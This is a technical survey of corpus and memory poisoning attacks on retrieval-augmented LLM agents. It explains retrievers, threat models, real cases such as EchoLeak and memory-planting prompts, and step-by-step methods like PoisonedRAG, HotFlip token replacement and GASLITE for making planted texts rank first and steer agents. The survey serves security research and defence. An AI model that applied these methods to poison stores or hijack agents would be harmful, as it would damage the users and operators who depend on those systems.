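# Adversarial evaluation of retrieval-augmented language model agents: attack methods, threat models and the choice of retriever

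## How agents retrieve information and how retrievers differ

A large language model generates text from patterns learned in training, which ends at some date. Developers who want it to use newer or private information often connect it to a store of texts. For each request, a component called the retriever selects the few most relevant texts, and the model writes its answer with those texts in its input. This technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retrieval-augmented agent also acts on what it retrieves, for instance by changing a database or braking a car.

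Much of the text in such stores comes from outsiders, such as Wikipedia editors, website owners and earlier users. Anyone who can add a text may therefore be able to change what the agent does. Security researchers measure this danger by planting texts and counting how often the agent retrieves them and makes a mistake. But each test uses a particular retriever, and retrievers compute relevance in quite different ways, so a planted text that ranks first with one may rank far lower with another.

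### One request from start to finish

Take an agent that answers questions about electronic health records. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked an agent of this type, along with a driving agent and a question-answering agent, using a method they named AgentPoison. Their account of the pipeline is a fair template. A doctor types a request, the query. An encoder, which is itself a neural network, converts the query into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The retriever compares that list with the embeddings of the stored texts, which the operator computed in advance, and returns the top-k, meaning the k texts with the highest similarity. (The paper prints "minimum" at this point, plainly a slip.) Software then pastes those texts into the model's prompt next to the query. The model's output names an action, such as a database lookup, and the software carries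 it out by calling a tool. In symbols:

a = LLM(q, R(q, D))

Here q is the query, D the store, R(q, D) the k texts that the retriever returns, and a the action.

Only the top k texts reach the model, and k is tiny compared with the size of the store. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, pass five texts to the model by default. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, searched 21 million Wikipedia passages and gave 20 to 100 as the usual range for k. An attacker must therefore first get the planted text into the top k, which is a separate problem from getting the model to go along with it.

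What the store holds partly determines how hard that first problem is. A document store holds passages from articles, manuals or web pages, and the model reads the same passage that the retriever matches against the query. So the text of a planted document has to both resemble the query and mislead the model.

A memory store keeps past tasks as pairs of an earlier query and its solution. The retriever compares the new query only with the earlier queries and returns the matching pairs, which the model uses as worked examples to imitate. An attacker can therefore write the query to get the pair retrieved and the solution to make the model take a harmful action. In AgentPoison, these actions include stopping a car suddenly and deleting a patient's data.

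A tool store holds short descriptions of the programs that an agent can call. A prompt can list a handful of tools, but listing hundreds is unwieldy, so a retriever can select the descriptions that fit the request. An attacker can then add a tool to the model's options by planting a description that ranks high. AgentPoison does not test this attack, since its agents call tools without searching for them.

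### Sparse and dense retrievers

BM25, the standard sparse retriever, scores a text by the words it shares with the query. A shared word adds more to the score if it is rare in the store and if it occurs often in the text, though each repeat adds less than the last. BM25 also lowers the scores of long texts. Karpukhin and colleagues tuned the constants that control these effects to 0.9 for repeats and 0.4 for length. BM25 ignores word order and has no neural network to train, but it can't match different words with the same meaning. In Karpukhin and colleagues' example, the question is "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and the passage with the answer mentions "the villain Sauron", but BM25 gives no credit for "villain".

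A dense retriever can match "bad guy" with "villain" because it compares embeddings, and a well-trained encoder gives the two phrases similar ones. DPR, the retriever built by Karpukhin and colleagues, uses two copies of BERT, a 2018 language model that Google designed for analysing text rather than generating it. One copy encodes questions and the other encodes passages, each as 768 numbers. This separation makes the search practical because the operator can embed all the passages once, and the system then has to embed only the query at query time. According to Chen and colleagues, agents commonly use a single encoder for both sides, which makes sense where the stored keys are themselves queries.

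Encoders learn what counts as similar mostly through contrastive training. Developers feed the network a query, one relevant passage and several irrelevant ones, called negatives, and adjust its weights to raise the relevant passage's score above the others. For one query, DPR's training minimises the loss

L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(sⱼ⁻)) ]

where s⁺ is the query's similarity to the relevant passage and sⱼ⁻ its similarity to the j-th negative. If the relevant passage scores 2 and a single negative scores 0, the loss is 0.13. Swap the scores and it is 2.13.

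ANCE and Contriever, two other BERT-type retrievers that appear very often in attack papers, train the same way as DPR. The three differ mainly in where the training passages come from. DPR starts from existing pairs of questions and passages. Its negatives are the passages that belong to other questions in the same batch, plus one that BM25 ranks high although it lacks the answer. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argued in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* that negatives from the same batch are mostly too easy, because nearly everything in a large corpus is obviously irrelevant. Such negatives produce almost no loss, so the model learns almost nothing from them. Their method, ANCE, searches the whole corpus with the model being trained and uses as negatives the wrong passages it currently ranks near the top.

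*Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) introduces Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs. Training uses two random spans from one document as the query and the relevant passage, and takes negatives from other documents. Because the two spans can overlap, training also rewards exact word matches, somewhat as BM25 does.

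End-to-end training works differently. It trains the retriever together with the language model that uses its results, so that the quality of the final prediction corrects both. The standard case is *REALM* (2020), which splits the probability of an output y for an input x into a retrieval step and a prediction step:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | z, x), summed over documents z

In pre-training, x is a sentence with some words blanked out and y is the missing words. According to the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), training rewards the retriever when the text it retrieves helps to fill the blanks and discourages it otherwise, so nobody has to label passages as relevant.

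Chen and colleagues sort dense retrievers into these two groups, with DPR, ANCE and BGE as contrastive, and REALM and a similar system, ORQA, as end-to-end, but the training methods overlap. ORQA's retriever is first pre-trained on a task that Izacard and colleagues describe as closely related to contrastive learning. According to *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Models* (2022), the original RAG system started from an already trained DPR and then trained only part of the retriever along with the generator. REALM's retriever was frozen when the system moved on to question answering. An attack that works on one retriever from each group has therefore been tested on two training histories that may have much in common.

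Newer dense retrievers use a large language model as the encoder. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes them as increasingly replacing the BERT type. A typical example is Qwen3-Embedding (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Embedding*), released in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Such a model processes text from left to right, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The developers therefore append an end marker and use the model's output at that position as the embedding, which contains 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the model's size. The training is still contrastive, first on about 150 million pairs generated by another language model and then on a smaller, cleaner set.

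Qwen3-Embedding also lets the operator add a written task instruction before each query, while the documents go in unchanged. The same query will therefore have different embeddings under different instructions. A BERT-type retriever such as Contriever has no such setting.

### Late interaction, reranking and repeated search

Squeezing a whole passage into one list of numbers loses detail. ColBERT, which Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, introduced, keeps one embedding for every token, a token being a word or piece of a word. For each token of the query it finds the most similar token in the text, and it adds up those maxima:

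S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

This is called late interaction because the query and text are compared only after the encoder has processed each separately. All the token embeddings have length one, so no query token can add more than 1 to the score, and a planted text must match many of the query's tokens to score well. Late interaction also requires more storage. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) needed 20 gigabytes to index a million short texts with ColBERT, compared with 3 for an ordinary dense retriever.

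Hybrid retrieval combines word matching with embeddings. In an early version, Karpukhin and colleagues pooled the top 2,000 passages from each of BM25 and DPR, then ranked the pool by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the DPR score. Other systems merge the two rankings and ignore the scores.

A reranker often follows the first retriever. It processes the query and one candidate text together, which allows a much closer comparison but means that nothing can be computed in advance. Doing this for millions of texts would take too much computation, so the reranker gets only the first retriever's best candidates. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reranks the top 100 in its evaluation. In the text-only Qwen3 series, the reranker is a language model whose prompt asks whether the text is relevant, yes or no, and the score comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.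 In such a system, the retriever must first select a planted text as a candidate, and the reranker, a different model, must then rank it highly.

Some agents also decide when and what to search. The model writes a query, reads the results, and repeats this until it has enough information. The poisoning benchmark of Zhang and colleagues includes these "loop" systems, as well as "conditional" ones that skip retrieval when they do not need it, and *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) evaluates retrievers inside agentic search. Any of the retrievers above can serve as the search component. However, the model now words the query instead of the user, so an attacker will find it harder to predict. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues had a chat system rewrite each query based on the earlier conversation, attacks built for the original wording became less effective.

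### Dot product and cosine similarity

Dense retrievers compare two embeddings in one of two ways. The dot product multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings, where the length is the square root of the sum of squares, so that only direction counts:

q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

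The difference is hard to picture with real embeddings of 768 numbers, but two numbers are enough to show it. Suppose the query is (1, 0).

| Text | Embedding | Length | Dot product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| B | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 3 | 0.71 |

Text A's embedding points in almost the same direction as the query's. Text B's embedding points 45 degrees away but is more than four times as long, so the dot product ranks B first while cosine ranks A first. Doubling B's embedding to (6, 6) would double its dot product without changing its cosine. If every embedding has length one, the two measures agree.

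The choice of similarity measure affects ordinary searches. Thakur and colleagues trained two models identically except for the similarity measure. The cosine model ranked shorter documents higher, and on a collection of COVID-19 papers it returned many entries that had a title but no abstract. The dot-product model returned longer documents and scored 15.3 points better on that collection, though it did worse on most of the others. The choice also affects security, because the dot product doesn't divide by vector length, so an attacker can raise a document's rank through its vector's length as well as its direction.

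Izacard and colleagues trained Contriever with the dot product, whereas Zhang and colleagues' poisoning benchmark runs it with cosine similarity by default. The two measures can rank the same planted text differently, but it is easy to lose track of which one a study used because both set-ups appear as "Contriever" in a results table.

### What the accuracy benchmarks measure

Published comparisons of retrievers often rely on a few public benchmarks. BEIR measures how well a retriever finds relevant texts in 18 English datasets it was not trained on, covering tasks from fact-checking to tweet search. Its score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant texts rank nearer the top of the first ten results. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) measures embeddings on eight kinds of task across 58 datasets. Retrieval is only one of the eight and reuses BEIR's data, so a high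 overall average can come largely from classification or clustering. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the de facto reference leaderboard. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) measures retrieval for 1,384 real questions whose relevant texts require reasoning to identify, such as a solved problem that uses the same theorem. *QReason* (2026) uses BRIGHT to test rerankers. All three benchmarks measure performance only on document stores that have not been attacked.

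### Corpus poisoning and its neighbours

Corpus poisoning means adding adversarial texts to the retrieval corpus without changing any model. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) presented it as a new attack on dense retrievers and injected at most 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) defines the attack as adding a set of passages, much smaller than the corpus, whose embeddings are so similar to those of certain queries that the retriever returns them.

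Training-data poisoning, unlike corpus poisoning, changes the language model's weights. The attacker adds documents to the text from which the model learns. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed barely grows with the size of the training set. Developers have to change the model to undo such an attack, whereas an operator who finds the texts planted in a corpus can delete them. An attacker could also tamper with the retriever's weights, but Zhang and colleagues consider this often unrealistic because it requires modifying a model that the victim usually gets from a trusted source.

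Jailbreaking means wording a prompt so that the model ignores its safety training. Zhang and colleagues count any alteration of the user's query as jailbreaking. AgentPoison does not fit neatly into this definition because its harmful content is in records planted in the store, but the retriever ranks those records at the top only when the query contains a trigger, so something must also add the trigger to the query.

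Indirect prompt injection is the attack closest to corpus poisoning, and the two often occur together. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) defined it as placing prompts in data that an application is likely to retrieve, and demonstrated it on Bing's chat system. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) similarly describes malicious instructions in third-party content. The term refers to what the planted text contains, which is an instruction to the model, while corpus poisoning refers to where the text is placed and how it gets retrieved. One passage can do both, and *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) found that injected instructions worked better when the corpus poisoning was more successful. A poisoned text can also contain no instruction and instead make a false claim or,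 as in AgentPoison, give the agent a bad example to copy.

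## What the attacker is assumed to know, control and want

A threat model states what the attacker can change, what they know and what they want. Researchers begin with one because these assumptions affect how hard it is to poison a document store. An attacker who can read the retriever's weights and knows the exact question a user will ask has a much easier job than one who edits a web page and hopes that an agent finds it. Two studies of the same retriever can report very different success rates only because they assumed attackers with different knowledge or access.

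### The parts of a threat model

In most studies, the attacker can add a limited number of texts to the store but cannot edit or delete existing ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, give one planted passage per 100,000 as an example. Their attacker controls only the text of a passage, whereas in some earlier work the attacker chooses the tokens that enter the retriever. This gives the attacker more power, because some token sequences never result from typed text.

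The attacker may also know something about the retriever, the language model, the contents of the store and the victim's queries. The usual labels, white-box and black-box, describe this knowledge poorly because papers apply them to different models. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for an attacker who can neither read the retriever's weights nor send it queries. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), the white-box attacker knows the reranker's weights but nothing about the retriever.

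Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels of knowledge about the victim's queries. An attacker who "knows all" has the complete list of target queries, often just one. An attacker who "knows what" has only a topic, such as a public figure. Because people can phrase queries about a topic in so many ways, this attacker collects or generates a small sample of them and writes passages meant to also rank high for queries outside the sample. An attacker who "knows (almost) nothing" also has only a sample, but targets queries on any subject.

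The levels differ greatly in difficulty. Ben-Tov and Sharif consistently got a planted passage ranked first when they targeted a single known query, but they needed a relatively high poisoning rate to reach queries on all subjects. They consider the topic level the most realistic. Someone who spreads a rumour about a politician wants to reach everyone who asks about that politician, however they word the question.

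The last part is the goal. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark is called RAG Security Bench, sort published attacks into three kinds:

- **Targeted poisoning:** the attacker wants a chosen answer to a chosen question, such as "Tim Cook" when a user asks who runs OpenAI.
- **Denial of service:** the attacker wants the system to refuse, for instance by replying "I don't know".
- **Trigger-based denial of service:** the attacker wants a refusal only when the query contains a certain string, such as "OpenAI".

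In the notation of the previous section, with P for the planted texts, the targeted attacker chooses P to maximise the share of target queries for which

LLM(q, R(q, D ∪ P)) = the chosen answer

For denial of service, a refusal replaces the chosen answer. For the trigger-based kind, the average runs only over queries that contain the trigger.

These goals suit question answering but leave out the worst things an agent can do. AgentPoison was built to cause harmful actions, but the benchmark classifies it as trigger-based refusal. The goals also leave out data theft, which was the aim of EchoLeak (described below), a well-documented attack on a deployed assistant.

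### Four attackers compared

The table compares four attacks, which later sections explain. PoisonedRAG plants texts for exact questions, and AgentPoison is the trigger attack from the previous section. GASLITE, by Ben-Tov and Sharif, appears here in its topic-level form. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, whose attacker is an ordinary user of the agent.

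| | PoisonedRAG | AgentPoison | GASLITE, topic level | MINJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | Adds documents | Adds records to a memory or document store | Adds passages | Sends queries, which the agent may save as records |
| Planted texts | Five per question | 2 to 20 in total | Can be 0.0001% of the store or less | Several, produced by the agent itself |
| Retriever | Unknown, or weights known | Weights known | Weights known | No access |
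| Language model | No access | Can run it to test triggers | Not part of the retrieval test | Sees its answers |
| Store contents | Cannot read them | Partly known | Cannot read them | Cannot read them |
| Victim's query | Exact question known | Must contain the trigger | Topic known | Must contain a known term, such as a patient's number |
| Goal | A chosen answer | A chosen action | A high rank for a chosen message | An answer based on another patient's data |

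AgentPoison assumes the most powerful attacker. Of the thirteen attacks in RAG Security Bench, it is the only one that Zhang and colleagues mark as requiring knowledge of the store's contents. The attacker needs this knowledge because the trigger has to move a query's embedding away from those of ordinary queries, which requires knowing roughly where the ordinary ones lie.

Chen and colleagues report a poisoning rate below 0.1% in all their experiments. That is true of the driving agent, which had 20 planted records among 23,000, but the health-records agent had 2 among about 700, or nearly 0.3%.

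### Access to the store

It is reasonable to assume that an attacker can add text to a store built from public sources. Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker can edit Wikipedia, post fake news or set up a website. They cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That estimate is for edits made just before someone copies Wikipedia, so it applies better to stores built from such copies than to agents that read the live site.

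It is harder to justify assuming that an attacker can add text to a private store. Chen and colleagues also appeal to Wikipedia, which is fair for their question-answering agent because its store holds Wikipedia passages, but the argument doesn't apply to a driving agent's memory of past traffic situations. They also argue that a third-party service may host the memory, but then the attacker has to break into that service or work there. Zou and colleagues likewise need an insider to poison a company's private documents.

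Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also object to the number of planted texts. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, they call it unrealistic to plant enough texts to outnumber those with the correct answer. They checked 50 questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer. PoisonedRAG plants five texts, which can fill the whole top five. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question, but the attacker must also know the correct answer. A determined vandal could probably plant five short texts, so I would not give the objection much weight for a single question.

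 Targeting a hundred questions takes 500 texts, however, and that many are harder to hide.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) describes its attacker as having "controlled" write access but does not evaluate whether any real deployment grants it.

Attackers can get write access much more easily when agents save their own memories. According to *Utility Under Attack* (2026), this access is an ordinary consequence of browsing the web, calling a tool whose output an attacker can influence, or sharing a memory with another agent. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker only publishes content. For the attack to succeed, an agent must come across the content, save it, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Any of these steps can fail, and the attacker gets no feedback from the victim's system about which one did.

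MINJA's attacker only needs to send queries, but all users must share one memory. Dong and colleagues defend this assumption by citing existing agent frameworks and ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. The ChatGPT example is weak because that setting concerns training on users' content and does not let one user's assistant search another's memories. A hospital agent is a better example, since staff who ask similar questions benefit from each other's records. Where each user has a separate memory, Dong and colleagues suggest that the attacker could hijack an account, which requires considerably more of the attacker than sending queries.

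The success of memory poisoning also depends on what the memory already holds. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a health-records agent with one pair of patients and 50 differently worded attacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but 6.67% of the time when it already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. With Llama-3.1-8B, legitimate records cut the rate from 52.94% to zero.

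This experiment was small, and the agent picked records by edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another) rather than by embeddings. A dense retriever might have ranked the malicious records differently. Still, an agent in daily use will rarely have an empty memory, and MINJA's published average success rate of 76.8% may be too high for such an agent.

### Knowledge of the weights

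An outsider can know a retriever's weights if the operator uses a public model. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program whose default retriever anyone can download. They also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* makes a similar case for rerankers, which are often small, public or easy to reverse-engineer.

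Ben-Tov and Sharif add that white-box tests measure the worst case. Weak attacks can make a retriever look safer than it is, and attackers may later obtain secret weights through a leak or by reconstructing them. White-box attacks can also be a starting point for black-box attacks and defences. These are good reasons to run white-box tests, but their success rates do not predict what ordinary attackers will achieve.

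White-box attacks typically use gradients to find the word substitutions likely to raise a planted text's score the most. The usual objection is that real attackers rarely work this way. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues titled a paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection for network intrusion detectors, whose weights outsiders cannot read and whose input data can be changed only in limited ways.

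Neither condition applies well to retrieval. Many retrievers are public, and a planted passage can contain almost any words. An attacker can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests trying random changes and keeping the best one. That attacker still needs a way to score each attempt, such as a copy of the retriever or a similar model.

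An attacker who knows the exact question gains almost nothing from also knowing the retriever's weights. PoisonedRAG's black-box version copies the target question into the planted text, while its white-box version uses the weights to optimise the text. Zhang and colleagues tested both on five standard question sets. The success rates never differed by more than three percentage points, and the black-box version did better on three of the sets. The weights should matter more to an attacker who targets a whole topic and so has no single question to copy.

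### The trigger in the victim's query

AgentPoison needs the victim's own query to contain its trigger. Chen and colleagues state assumptions about the store and the weights, but not about how the trigger gets into the query. A user is unlikely to type it by accident, since the published example for the health-records agent is a pair of unrelated words. Dong and colleagues object that attackers often have no access to other users' queries. Zhang and colleagues test AgentPoison on queries that already contain the trigger.

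The attacker could be the user and type the text into the query directly. A hospital employee, for example, might want the agent to delete a record and be blamed for it, but an employee with that much access may have simpler options. The text could also get in when software builds the query from outside data, such as a form that a patient has filled in. Or the victim could copy a prompt from a website or click a link that fills one in.

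Microsoft (2026) found companies using links that open an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt. But an attacker who controls part of the prompt can often write an instruction there directly, as these companies did. A trigger would be more useful where a filter blocks suspicious instructions but lets odd words through. AgentPoison's threat is therefore possible but narrow, because the same attacker must reach both the store and the victim's query.

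### Demonstrations and observed attacks

Security researchers have shown that several of these assumptions hold for real products. These demonstrations are weaker evidence than an observed attack, which also shows that someone other than a researcher thought the attack was worth the effort.

EchoLeak is a demonstrated attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an outsider could steal data by sending one crafted email, without logging in and without the victim clicking anything. Copilot would retrieve the email while answering an employee's question and follow the instructions in it. Security researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack,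 as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports.

The case directly supports the write-access assumption, since anyone who can email an employee can add text to what Copilot searches. Aim Labs also did not need to know the employee's exact question. An attacker could make retrieval more likely by sending one long email that the system splits into chunks, or several emails, with passages that match many likely questions. This takes more text than a gradient-based attack but does not require access to the weights.

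Demonstrations from 2026 concern assistants' memories. *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026) reports on MemGhost, an attack that plants false memories by email. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false information in 49% of cases. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* presents a scenario from the security vendor Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads hidden text on a travel page, saves it as a fact and recommends the attacker's booking service a month later. The article presents this as a threat model, and nobody has reported it as a real incident.

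Microsoft's findings, by contrast, come from real email traffic. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had written to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memories. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools made the links easy to produce.

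Microsoft counted attempts, but it is unclear how often they worked. Their effects varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The attempts still confirm that outsiders will try to write to an assistant's memory through the user's own prompt, with a goal close to targeted poisoning. The companies asked the assistant to remember them, which required no access to the model's weights and no optimised trigger.

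### OWASP and NIST categories

Security teams often classify such risks with lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses. Its 2026 list for agents includes "Memory and Context Poisoning" (ASI06). *OWASP ASI06* (2026), by the agent memory software vendor Vectorize, applies the category to document stores, vector databases, conversation history and shared context. In OWASP's separate 2025 list for language model applications, prompt injection comes first, and an entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings also covers poisoned retrieval stores.

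Vectorize distinguishes memory poisoning from prompt injection by how long the effect lasts. A prompt injection ends with the session, while a poisoned memory can influence the agent weeks later. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia makes the same distinction in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). In practice, the two overlap. Microsoft classified its "Summarize with AI" cases as both prompt injection and memory poisoning under MITRE ATLAS, another catalogue of attacks on AI, because the injected prompt plants the memory. EchoLeak's email also stays in the mailbox between sessions, although its instructions take effect only when Copilot retrieves it.

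In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead treats poisoning a retrieval store as a form of indirect prompt injection, even where the planted text merely states a falsehood. It sorts attacks by what they damage. Making the system give a false answer chosen by the attacker violates integrity, forcing it to refuse reduces availability, and stealing data, as in EchoLeak, compromises privacy.

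## Attacks that make a planted text rank first

A planted text must rank in the retriever's top k and then lead the language model to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and they designed PoisonedRAG to handle the two because they can conflict. A text identical to the user's question will rank near the top but contains no answer, while a persuasive false article may rank below the genuine passages.

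PoisonedRAG builds each planted text from two parts. GPT-4 first writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker gives this passage to a model as its only context and asks GPT-4 for a new one if the model doesn't produce the false answer. This took one to three attempts on average. The attacker then adds a second part in front, only to get the text retrieved. In the black-box version this part is the question itself, while in the white-box version the attacker starts with the question and changes its words to bring the whole text's embedding closer to the question's.

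The main test used 100 questions from each of three sets. Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million) draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO draws on 8.8 million web passages. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question, retrieved five texts with Contriever and used Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. The black-box attack produced the false answer for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO.

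### How far copying the question goes

Zou and colleagues also planted each part on its own, and tried a direct instruction to give the false answer, with the question included.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: planted texts retrieved | Natural Questions: false answers | HotpotQA: planted texts retrieved | HotpotQA: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
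| False passage only | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Instruction containing the question | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

On Natural Questions, the attack needs both the copied question and the false passage. The false passage alone changes more answers than expected from its retrieval figure, because retrieving two or three of the five planted texts can be enough to change an answer. On HotpotQA, the copied question adds nothing. Questions there are about twice as long, so a passage that answers one probably already repeats most of the question's content.

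Copying the question into a planted text works less well when the rest of the text is unrelated to it. Ben-Tov and Sharif attached MS MARCO queries to unrelated toxic statements, and the planted text reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of the queries, depending on the retriever. ANCE had the lowest rate, but when Zou and colleagues used PoisonedRAG to attack ANCE on MS MARCO, 91% of their planted texts reached the top five. The most likely reason for the difference is that PoisonedRAG's false passages are already about the question.

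The attack also weakens when an agent does the searching. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that writes its own search queries and can search several times before it answers, and the attack's success rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. The agent's rewording of the questions can explain only part of this drop, since the attack still succeeded for 79% to 93% of questions when GPT-4 paraphrased them before an ordinary search. Repeated searches may also retrieve more genuine evidence, but the experiment did not separate the two causes.

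### Gradient-guided word replacement

An attacker who doesn't know the question can't copy it into the planted text, which makes the attack harder. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, by Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, was the first work to poison a retrieval corpus for a broad range of queries that the attacker has not seen. Their method adapts HotFlip, a 2018 technique for choosing which words of a text to replace.

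The difficulty is that text doesn't change by small amounts. A passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, about the size of BERT's, allow 1.5 million different single replacements, and running the encoder on every one of them at each step would take far too long. HotFlip estimates their effects instead. Before an encoder processes a text, it looks up a list of numbers for each token, written e below. The attacker computes the gradient g at one position, which gives the direction in which those numbers would have to move to raise the similarity fastest. Replacing token t with token t′ then changes the similarity by roughly

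(e(t′) − e(t)) · g

The old token's contribution is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank all replacements by e(t′) · g alone, which takes a single matrix multiplication. If g is (2, −1), a token whose vector e(t′) is (1, 0) scores 2 and one whose vector is (0, 1) scores −1. The estimate is reliable only for small changes to the vector, and swapping a token makes a large change. The attacker therefore runs the encoder on the few most promising candidates and keeps the best.

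Zhong and colleagues started with a random passage from the corpus and edited it over 5,000 steps, each time trying to raise its average similarity to a set of training questions. To make several passages, they grouped similar questions using k-means clustering and wrote one passage for each group. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for a question not used in the optimisation.

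With Contriever, a single planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84% of unseen Natural Questions, compared with 1% for ANCE and none for DPR. Fifty passages raised the rate to 34% for ANCE and 19% for DPR, and 500 raised it to at least 50% for every dense retriever tested. The attack also worked across subjects. Fifty passages optimised on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94% of questions in a financial collection with Contriever.

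ColBERT was harder to attack. Fifty passages reached the top 20 for 12% of questions, or 20% when each passage had 250 tokens rather than 50. This fits how ColBERT scores texts, since a longer passage has more tokens to match with the query's. The attack failed against BM25, which never ranked the passages in the top 20. Optimising for shared words had produced passages that repeated one common word, such as "what", fifty times.

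These passages are mostly gibberish, so they meet the retrieval condition but not the generation condition. When Zou and colleagues ran the method on Natural Questions, the retriever returned 99% of the planted texts, but the model gave the false answer only 1% of the time. In one version, Zhong and colleagues made the passages carry a message by requiring each to open with a fixed sentence from a conspiracy theory. With Contriever, the success rate dropped from 84% to 12% for one passage and from 98% to 60% for ten.

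### Aiming at the average query

GASLITE, by Ben-Tov and Sharif, also places a fixed message at the start of each passage, but it follows the message with 100 tokens that the attacker is free to choose. Ideally the attacker would choose them to maximise the share of target queries for which the passage reaches the top k. That requires knowing how similar the competing passages are, and this attacker cannot read the store. GASLITE therefore maximises the average similarity between the planted passage p and a sample of n target queries. With E for the encoder, this average is

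(1/n) Σ E(qᵢ) · E(p) = [(1/n) Σ E(qᵢ)] · E(p)

The two sides are equal because a sum of dot products with the same vector equals the dot product of the sum with that vector. The expression in square brackets is the average embedding of the queries. The attacker computes it once, then looks for a text whose embedding is as similar to it as possible, regardless of the number of queries in the sample. Zhong and colleagues maximised the same quantity but wrote it as an average over separate queries.

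The formula also explains why a narrow topic is easier to capture than a broad one. Suppose two queries have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles to each other. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), is 45 degrees from each, so a passage placed there has a cosine of 0.71 with both. If the queries are only 20 degrees apart, the midpoint is 10 degrees from each and the cosine is 0.98. If a passage needs a cosine of 0.85 to enter the top ten, the planted passage enters it for both of the close queries but for neither of the distant ones.

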